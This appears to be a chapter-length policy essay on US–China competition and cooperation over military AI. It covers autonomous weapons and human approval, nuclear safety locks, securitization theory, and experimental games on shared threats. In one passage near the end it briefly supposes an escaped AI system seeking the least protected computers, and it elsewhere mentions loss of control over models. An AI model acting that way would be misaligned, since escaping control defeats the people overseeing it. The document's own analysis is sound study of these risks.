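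On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and other robotic weapons for all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. One example is the war in Ukraine, where drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties.

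The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Its planners have until 1 October 2027 to bring it to initial readiness, and the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quoted a mission statement about building cheap unmanned weapons rapidly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Vincent's summary of the mission mentions neither human judgment nor recall, though a one-page memo on deadlines is an unlikely place for safety rules. The Army plans to field autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous weapons for long-range fire by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

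The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported, although the request depended on a separate spending package that Congress had not yet passed.

Two days before he announced the command, Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless a change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is defensible, because a soldier under drone attack may be safer with a partly tested weapon than with none. But there is no obvious limit to how far the same reasoning could shorten reviews, because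 an enemy will always be about to field something faster.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers a manual on choosing targets that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The manual describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas today a person starts it. It warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true because the manual is referring to future systems.

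Whether an army requires human approval for every shot can depend on what its rival does, which was not true of the recall switch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule gives an army a benefit of 4 by preventing malfunctions but also slows it down. Against an enemy that waits for approval too, the delay does 2 points of harm, so the rule is worth keeping. Against an enemy whose weapons fire on their own, the delay does 10 points of harm, and the army drops the rule. If each side expects the other to drop it, both will, and each loses the net gain of 2 it would have had if both had kept it. Each side's self-interest therefore protects controls that hinder it little in battle, but does much less to protect human approval, which many people regard as the most important control.

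A person can also remain formally in charge without deciding much. Under the directive, a system that finds and ranks targets counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets. An operator who approves a long list in a few minutes seems to meet that test. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the rules should treat the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

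### Chinese papers and the Political Declaration

China has published no directive comparable to the Pentagon's 3000.09, so outsiders have to rely on its diplomatic papers and on articles by its military researchers. Its 2021 position paper on military AI urged states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can halt them at any time. It also asked major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage, a request that no American administration is likely to accept.

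A 2022 Chinese paper for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable ones are lethal, operate without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely constrain China. The paper is therefore weak evidence of restraint, but fairly good evidence that Chinese officials, like American ones, regard a weapon nobody can stop as worthless.

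Chinese military researchers worry about reliability in more practical terms. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of their journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concern about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. These researchers may exaggerate the problems to win funding, and they don't set policy. But the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, so it has its own reason to distrust weapons that act unpredictably. These concerns haven't stopped China from building drones and robotic vehicles, and it displayed many of them at its military parade in September 2025.

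The United States tried to turn its own practice into an international norm with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Several of these points closely follow the Pentagon's principles. The declaration is not binding and has no means of checking compliance.

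More than 50 countries, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed the American declaration on military AI by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that passage later in 2023 when it invited other countries to join. China signed a looser call to action on military AI at a conference in The Hague in the same month that the United States launched its declaration, so it probably stayed out of the declaration more because of who wrote it than because of what it requires. A measure that serves both armies' interests can still fail politically if one side appears to be signing the other's rules.

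### Sharing locks with a rival

If both militaries want control, one might help the other get it. The United States faced this choice with permissive action links, switches inside nuclear weapons that keep them from arming until someone enters the right code.

The locks on American nuclear weapons arose from a worry that allies might use the weapons without authorisation. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by little more than an American sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

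Commanders were less enthusiastic about the locks than civilians were. Some feared that a code would not arrive in time or that a lock would fail, leaving them with a useless bomb, and the Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying conflict as one between "always" and "never": a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Generals tended to worry about "always". Civilian leaders had to impose the locks, so armed forces do not always want control measures for themselves.

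In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with China, Pakistan and Russia from the 1990s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. Soviet engineers could design their own locks from the basic idea, so the Americans did not have to reveal any circuits. It is hard to establish how much the speech contributed to later Soviet locks.

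More complicated devices have to fit the design of the warhead, so an expert who explains one may reveal how the weapon works. Ding argues that this kind of help depends on trust between the two countries' scientists. American and Russian laboratories built such trust in the 1990s, and the United States helped Russia guard its warheads and nuclear material. Contacts with Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but collapsed at its end, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States also declined to give China its lock technology.

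The United States helped Pakistan with fences, surveillance and training but withheld the locks for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officers were also wary of accepting American devices, because they might have contained a hidden way to disable the weapons. Trump's order that no company should be able to switch off American military AI reflects the same fear. The Chinese army and the Pentagon would hardly install each other's safety software.

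For AI weapons, the equivalent of McNaughton's speech is already public. Chinese officers can read in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon unable to finish its task within its limits should stop or ask its operator, and that engineers should retest it after an update. The technical details are more sensitive, because an American engineer who explained how to protect a targeting system from deception would also reveal how to deceive American systems that lacked the protection.

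Helping a rival make its AI weapons more reliable has another drawback, because a weapon that follows orders is also a stronger one. A lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the explosion more powerful, though it may make a government more willing to move the weapon closer to the front. If distrust of their own systems is slowing Chinese commanders down, as the articles Bresnick read suggest, American advice that removed that distrust would speed up deployment. Washington might still prefer a Chinese drone that never fires by accident to one that sometimes does. But it would be choosing between fewer accidents and a weaker opponent, so the effects of such help cannot be fully separated from the rivalry.

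### What an agreement could add

If each army will install recall switches anyway, a treaty requiring them achieves little. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons probably didn't require either government to change what it was doing, and the same may be true of their November 2026 understanding on military decisions.

An army acting only in its own interest, however, will spend too little on safety when an accident also hurts the other side. Suppose a better monitoring system costs an army 6. It saves that army 4 in expected losses, and saves its rival another 4 because a stray drone is less likely to start a clash between them. Neither will buy the system alone, since it would lose 2. If both buy it, each pays 6, saves 8 and comes out 2 ahead. An agreement is useful for controls that cost more than they are worth to one army but less than they are worth to both together.

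An international commitment may also help a government keep a rule that its own commanders want to drop. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time, and Trump has ordered it to review the text every year. Withdrawing from an international commitment takes a more public decision. Verification is the weak point, because a foreign government can't tell by watching a drone whether a person approved its attack. The United States and China would have to start with things they can show each other, such as explanations after an accident, or leave the rules on human approval unchecked.

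Armed forces' interests also cover only part of AI. A general has good reason to care whether a drone returns when recalled, but much less reason to care how carefully a company tests a chatbot before release. Yet a failure in a leading commercial model could harm both countries even if no army had deployed it.

Some military requirements may spread to these models. In a memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize research into making AI more reliable and controllable, and to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. A company that wants to supply them will have to show that its model follows orders. But he also asked for those models "without delay", and a model that reliably obeys an officer may still help a terrorist who steals a copy.

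## Studies of official language: how AI became a national security matter

Commanders want reliable weapons no matter how politicians talk about AI, but agreements between governments depend more on that talk. A president who has told voters that AI will decide the nation's future will struggle to explain why he accepted a limit on it. In 2016 the Obama White House published a report on AI that dealt mainly with research, jobs and fairness. By 2026 Trump was promising a lasting AI advantage over every adversary. If AI became a national security matter because of how officials and companies described it, they might be able to reverse that by describing it differently, which would make joint safety measures easier.

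### How an issue becomes a security matter

Researchers usually study such changes with securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but applied it to the economy, politics, society and the environment as well as to war. They studied how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival, leaving aside whether the danger is real.

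Securitization begins when someone with authority says that something valuable, usually the state but sometimes a currency, a language or a species, may not survive. If the audience agrees, whether legislators, generals or voters, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secret programmes or a sudden ban on trade. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which securitization succeeds only once a political community shares the belief in the threat. By that standard Nixon's case for Safeguard mostly failed, because Congress would not pay for most of it.

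Buzan and his colleagues call the speaker's claim a speech act because saying it is an action, like making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends asking of any such claim whose security is at stake, what threatens it and who provides the protection. Different speakers answer these questions differently for AI.

| | In Washington | In Beijing | Among those who warn of a danger to everyone |
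|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Presidents, security officials, company executives | Party leaders, central ministries | Scientists, some company executives |
| What is in danger | American power and democracy | China's rise and Communist Party rule | Humanity |
| What threatens it | China | Dependence on foreign technology, uncontrolled information | Loss of control, misuse |
| Who has to agree | Congress, voters, allies | Local governments, firms, researchers, the public | The great powers |
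| Measures | Chip controls, military spending, fewer rules for companies | State support for the industry, controls on AI services | Joint limits, which governments have mostly not adopted |

The theory describes how securitization works but not why people attempt it. That is a serious gap for AI, because an official who fears a disaster and a company that wants a contract may use the same words.

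### Back to ordinary politics

In the reverse process, desecuritization, people stop treating an issue as a question of survival and return to debating and bargaining over it. Wæver usually preferred this, because security talk shuts down debate and gives officials more power. Emergency measures by rival states can also leave all of them less safe.

The political scientist Lene Hansen later distinguished several ways an issue can stop being treated as a security matter. Rivals can agree to live with a conflict on calmer terms, as the superpowers did in the 1970s, or they can settle the dispute. A new threat can replace the old one. Officials can also stop mentioning the issue, though this may leave people in real danger unheard.

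Sun Chenghao proposes that the United States and China see themselves as "co-risk bearers." AI would still be a security matter, but the threat would be an accident or a terrorist instead of the other country. A short commentary by Gu (2024), *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*, goes further by asking the two governments to build their talks around AI for schools and medical research in poor countries, because security concerns kept getting in the way. That would probably be easier to agree on, but it would leave loss of control and misuse off the agenda. The two governments could therefore separate AI risk from their rivalry while still treating AI as a security matter, but they would have to worry about the same danger.

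### Washington: from misuse by anyone to misuse by China

In 2017 the Trump administration's National Security Strategy called China a strategic competitor, and the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence contractors and officials took the Chinese plan as a challenge. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired magazine. It reviews 62 academic publications that used the phrase, along with selected government and think-tank documents.

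He and Heeks distinguish "race" or "competition" from "arms race" and "cold war", which present the other country as an enemy. Writers who accept the cold war comparison mostly argue that AI has both civilian and military uses, spreads easily and attracts heavy military investment. Critics reply that these writers exaggerate China's strength. One source counted 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. Another cited the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces. But the model count covers only one year and is weak evidence of how close the best models are.

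In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress that China's progress should concern all Americans. It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials in 2021 and 2022 worried at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, then about China in particular. Sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022.

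Congress heard similar language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. One recurring theme it identifies is "AI nationalism". Senators and executives spoke of regulating AI in an American way, and the head of one AI company cautioned senators against the Chinese approach. At that point, a contrast with China could still be an argument for American regulation.

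By 2025 speakers were using the contrast with China mainly to oppose regulation. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that hostile foreign adversaries were turning AI into a weapon. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission to the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws argued that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to an essay on Lawfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such language turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

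Seán Ó héigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has been the most prominent in arguing that companies promoted the race for their own benefit. He and three colleagues traced the arguments through newspaper advertisements, testimony, company submissions and government plans in a paper that Transformer's article draws on. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell software to the Pentagon, warned of Chinese military AI while winning large defence contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done in Washington.

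This is good evidence that the argument was useful to companies, but weaker evidence that they caused the change in policy, because the article gives striking examples without counting how often officials used the argument before they heard it from companies. Firms also disagreed about what winning required. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, and both said their policy would help America win. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, which studies anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the arms race narrative, suggests another reason some audiences were receptive.

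### Beijing: mobilizing at home

China's leaders have presented AI as a security matter too, but mainly to people inside China. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied the official Chinese discourse on AI and concluded that the central government used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced this language to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and thought tension with the United States had strengthened it. He also warned that it could turn China inward and damage the industry it was supposed to promote.

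*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success after its release in late 2022 made Chinese officials fear losing the technological competition and losing control of what people in China read. Beijing responded with rules for generative AI. These rules slowed Chinese companies down, so they are hard to explain as part of a race with America.

The theory fits China less well than it fits the United States. Vuori notes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that scholars developed it in a very different political setting. A party that already censors the press and directs large companies has less need to declare an emergency before taking exceptional measures. Zeng's work partly answers this objection, because Beijing still has to persuade provincial officials and investors to put money and effort into its priorities. Even so, Zeng argued in a 2022 book that economic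 goals shape Chinese AI policy more than security does.

The main planning documents support that view. China's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore. The state planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. But He and Heeks found that Chinese military writers call AI a focal point of competition between major powers. Beijing's diplomats reject the phrase "new cold war" and accuse American politicians who restrict technology sales of a "cold war mentality".

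In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US–China race for global dominance a fiction in significant respects. He argued that almost all the people promoting its stronger forms are in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between American companies. His evidence is strongest on AGI. It doesn't show that the Chinese government treats AI as an ordinary industry. Zeng's research suggests that Chinese leaders had their own reasons for treating it as a security matter, and their concerns differ from those of American leaders.

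American language can still change Chinese behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

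### Shared words, different meanings

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts issued by the United States, China and the European Union between 2023 and 2025, using semantic network analysis, which maps the words that tend to appear together. All three write about safety, risk and accountability, but they use these words alongside different terms. American texts mostly concern managing particular harms from particular uses and leave companies a lot of room to regulate themselves. Translation makes the comparison harder, since Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security.

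Guo and Zhang describe the resulting regulatory systems as mutually unintelligible, which is probably too strong, because a map of neighbouring words can't show whether two negotiators understand each other. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. The work is slow, but it suggests that people can clear up differences of meaning.

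Other researchers have found more common ground, partly because they looked for it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiled statements by policymakers and technical experts about advanced AI safety and international cooperation. Experts in both countries seemed to share an understanding of some concrete dangers. But the study left out statements about US–China competition and military AI, where disagreement would be greatest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded national policy documents alongside company technical reports, which do not represent either government's position.

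Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, used government documents and strategy papers to reconstruct the story each power tells about AI, its rivals and its own aims. Their results suggest that the race between the United States and China is intensifying, that the wish for status may be one of its causes, and that the scope for cooperation varies across aspects of AI. If status matters, Beijing may value equal treatment in a joint statement even where the practical commitment is small.

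### A threat to the nation or to everyone

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver gave the name macrosecuritization to claims that something threatens a group much larger than one nation, such as humanity or civilisation. Such a claim can justify measures that cut across national interests. Vuori studied how China aligned itself with four candidates that scholars had proposed (the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror), using leaders' speeches, white papers, ministry statements and some leaked documents.

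Vuori points out that speaking for humanity can also be a bid for power. A state that persuades others to accept its account of a global threat gains a leading position, and its appeals to humanity may hide whose interests they serve. American officials can therefore suspect that Xi's calls for global AI governance are an attempt to lead that governance, and Chinese officials can suspect the same of American safety proposals.

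In his dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act against threats to human survival. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. Sears argued that because no world government can speak for humanity, the great powers decide whether the world treats a threat as an emergency. They may agree on extraordinary measures if the danger is described mainly as a threat to humanity, which he called "humanity securitization", but if "national securitization" prevails, they fear each other more than the common threat and put their own power first.

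Sears thought three conditions influence which description prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much power domestic groups have over the government's view of a threat, and what those groups want;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the danger.

He studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch opened the atomic talks at the United Nations by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. Under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. American forces tested two atomic bombs in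 the Pacific that July, during the talks. Both governments spoke of a danger to mankind, but each refused terms that would have left it weaker than the other.

The superpowers agreed to a treaty banning biological weapons, though perhaps not because they put humanity first. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty, largely because its nuclear forces made them unnecessary and because poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon. The limit therefore served its national interest. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

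All three of Sears's conditions currently favour national securitization of AI. China's models have come close to American ones, so the United States feels insecure about its lead. The companies that profit from AI have great influence in Washington, although some of their chief executives now want the industry to slow down. Bessent and Xi have both described AI as decisive for their countries' futures. Sears's theory predicts that the two governments will hold talks and issue declarations but take no extraordinary joint measures, which is roughly what has happened so far.

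The theory of relative gains makes much the same prediction, so this record can't show which explanation is right. There are also only three cases, and knowing how the talks ended may make it easy to decide which description prevailed. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) say that nobody has succeeded in macrosecuritizing nuclear weapons or climate change, and they find the existing explanations ad hoc. They look instead to ideas about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out. If they are right, ending great-power rivalry would not be enough for macrosecuritization to succeed.

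Sears may also have drawn the contrast too sharply, because a government can believe both descriptions at once. In Grieco's formula, fear of the other country raises k, while fear of a disaster raises each government's own gain from an agreement, so a government that feels both may still sign. Its decision then depends more on the strength of each fear than on which phrase officials prefer. Sears (2020) warned in *Existential Security* that a national security approach could make threats to humanity worse, but a government that sees an AI accident as a threat to its own citizens has a national reason to cooperate.

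### Can governments reverse the framing?

Nuclear weapons are the discouraging example. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the bomb to explain how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and become stuck with it. It first points to the benefits that governments believe the weapons bring, even though relying on them in the long run invites catastrophe. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, adds that the routines of nuclear deterrence themselves make states feel secure. AI could become locked in faster, since companies and consumers, as well as armies, will depend on it.

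The American treatment of encryption is more encouraging. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed an arms export licence to sell it abroad. Intelligence agencies defended the rule. Software companies objected that foreign firms were selling equivalent products, and privacy campaigners also opposed the rule. That year the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption out of the munitions category, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions. The dangers that worried the agencies remained, but the restrictions had become expensive and were not working well.

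Something similar began to happen with AI chips in 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that a consensus in Washington that had put national security above technology sales to rivals was breaking down. American companies wanted foreign customers, and the controls seemed to have encouraged Chinese innovation at least as much as they had contained it. The administration loosened the controls and turned to exporting American chips and models around the world, but officials still talked about a race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology.

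Beijing has loosened rules as well. Its draft regulations on generative AI in April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the truth of their training data. The final version that July was milder and exempted systems not offered to the public. The two governments have also softened their language towards each other at times. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue cooperating on AI, months before they agreed to official talks.

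These cases show that security framing can loosen as well as tighten, but most of them help trade more than safety. Companies that lose money because of a restriction lobby to remove it. A joint limit on AI development would also cost them money, so they would probably lobby against that too. A government could stop treating chips as a security matter and still refuse to slow AI development.

### What the words show about beliefs

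Officials may use security language because they are afraid, because it wins votes or contracts, or because it gives them something to trade away. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Chinese complaints about "overstretching" national security may be sincere, but a country that wanted to buy more chips would also make them.

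Private remarks are somewhat better evidence than public ones. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with senior Biden officials had come back to beating China, whatever the officials said in public. That suggests real conviction, though officials also brief reporters to persuade. Historians learned of Kissinger's private doubts about Safeguard only from declassified records. Researchers have no comparable records for AI, and Chinese ones may never be released.

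What governments spend or give up reveals more about their beliefs than what they say. The 2022 chip controls cost American companies sales, so the officials who imposed them probably believed in the threat. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize its computing power, which suggests that it does not see AGI as an urgent matter of survival. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because China also has fewer advanced chips to centralize.

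Insincere language can still make cooperation harder. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

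## Experiments, surveys and past emergencies: whether a common threat makes rivals cooperate

The hope that a shared danger could bring Washington and Beijing together rests on the old idea that a common enemy unites rivals. At the Geneva summit of 1985, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, uses the story to introduce research in which adversaries who face a common enemy start to like each other. Aliens would be an easier case than AI, though, because neither superpower would have built them or would have to give up anything it valued to defeat them.

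### The idea and its early tests

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a struggle with outsiders forces a group to concentrate its energies and centralise its activities, according to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*. Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, added that conflict with some people can produce coalitions with others, even between groups that are hostile to each other. Diplomats who want to use AI risk to improve relations need the kind of coalition Coser described. The unity within groups that Simmel described could work against them, because Americans may unite against China and Chinese against the United States.

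*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviewed work from several disciplines on the idea that a common enemy, which can be nature, a person or a group, makes rivals cooperate. One explanation from game theory is that a threat makes each player's effort more critical, so players who slack off hurt themselves more. But *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein, 1976) found that outside conflict does not always make a group more cohesive and that the effect depends on other conditions.

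The best-known experiment supporting the idea that a common threat makes rivals cooperate took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete until they were raiding each other's cabins. Eating and watching films together did little to reduce the hostility, but working together to find a fault in the camp's water supply and to pull a stalled truck helped. Sherif's team had blocked the water and told the boys that vandals might be to blame, so neither group suspected the other, and both needed the water equally.

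### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

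If each of the ten players buys 15 chips, they spend €6 apiece and the group is safe. A player who buys nothing instead saves €6 but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others pay.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the players learned where it was only after they had bought. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a player who spent €1 on a chip got back only €0.20, although the group gained €2. The group would have done best to buy all 200 chips, but each player would rather have left the expensive ones to the others.

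| What the players did not know | Average group proposal | Average group purchase | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: threshold and loss both fixed | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two groups still failed, each because one member bought far fewer chips than promised. When players did not know the threshold, they proposed more and pledged about 16 chips each, but bought about eight. Four of those 20 groups bought enough to have a small chance of escaping disaster, but none escaped it.

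In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large. The players behaved as predicted, and were very sensitive to uncertainty near the dividing line between success and failure.

For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability beyond which developers could no longer control a model. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether there is a single one. Any cap on the computing power used in training would therefore be a guess, and each government would be tempted to propose a strict limit but only keep to a looser one. A better test for dangerous behaviour could help the two countries cooperate by reducing this uncertainty, even if it did not make any model safer.

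The game is a poor match for the United States and China. Ten players shared the damage, whereas each of two countries would bear much more of it. If two players split the whole group's gains and losses, a €1 chip would return exactly €1 to its buyer, who would no longer gain by leaving the purchase to the other player. Snidal's finding that concern for relative gains is worst between two states is less encouraging. The students were also strangers with equal budgets and had no reason to mind if someone else ended up richer. The size of the loss varied but never fell below €10, while some officials think the loss from uncontrolled AI may be zero.

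Groups did worse in another well-known game, even though they knew the target. Six players start with €40 each and must together contribute €120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, they risk losing whatever they have kept. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts that only about half the groups reached the target when the risk of losing everything was 90%, and most failed when it was lower. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's game may have done better because they could announce their intentions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested this by letting some groups of three, seven or eleven people exchange simple messages during a similar game, and found that the messages helped.

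When players in the €120 game started with unequal sums, between €20 and €60, they shared the effort unfairly. Hurlstone's review of such games also covers differences in wealth, exposure to the danger and responsibility for causing it. The United States and China differ in at least two of these, since the United States has far more computing power and its companies have built most of the leading models.

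### Accidents and attackers

Whether a common threat makes rivals cooperate also depends on whether the threat can choose its target. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, modelled two defenders who share something that one successful attack would destroy. Suppose it is worth 10 to each, and protection costs each of them 6. If the threat is an accident, equally likely to strike either defender, one who pays for protection when the other doesn't expects 5 − 6 = −1, while the unprotected partner expects 5. If both paid, each would get 4. But each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both end up with nothing.

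An intelligent attacker changes the defenders' incentives because it sees who is unprotected and strikes there. A defender who doesn't pay for protection gets nothing, even if its partner pays. If both already pay, neither has a reason to stop, and each should start paying if it is at least 60% sure that the other will.

Terrorists looking for an AI model to help them make a pathogen would behave like this attacker, because they would choose the model with the weakest safeguards, whichever country it came from. A laboratory accident is more like a flood, which does not seek out the weakest defence. This is a reason to expect cooperation to be easier against misuse than against accidents, although an escaped AI system might also look for the least protected computers. The argument assumes that one breach ruins everything, which is not true of most cyberattacks. It also does not apply to cheap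 precautions. If protection cost less than 5 in the example, each defender would pay for it even against accidents, much as armies fit recall switches to their drones without a treaty.

People may also respond more readily to rivals than to accidents for psychological reasons. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, had 120 people in Canada play a business game in groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, the group faced a random risk of failure, which members could lower by paying into a common fund. Half the groups heard that failure meant being outcompeted by rival firms, and the other half that it meant running out of money. The rules were identical, and fewer than 6% of the words in the instructions differed. Players who heard about rivals contributed a share of their money about seven percentage points higher, but the difference shrank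 as the risk grew.

Before deciding what to pay, each player could also spend money to make the risk look higher or lower to the others. The players exaggerated the risk in nearly every round. Those who held the best-paid position exaggerated rival threats slightly more than others. The sums were small, but the result helps explain why governments distrust each other's warnings about AI. A Chinese official may well suspect that an American company is exaggerating a danger to control its competitors, and some Chinese commentators suspected Anthropic of this.

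### Rivals who already distrust each other

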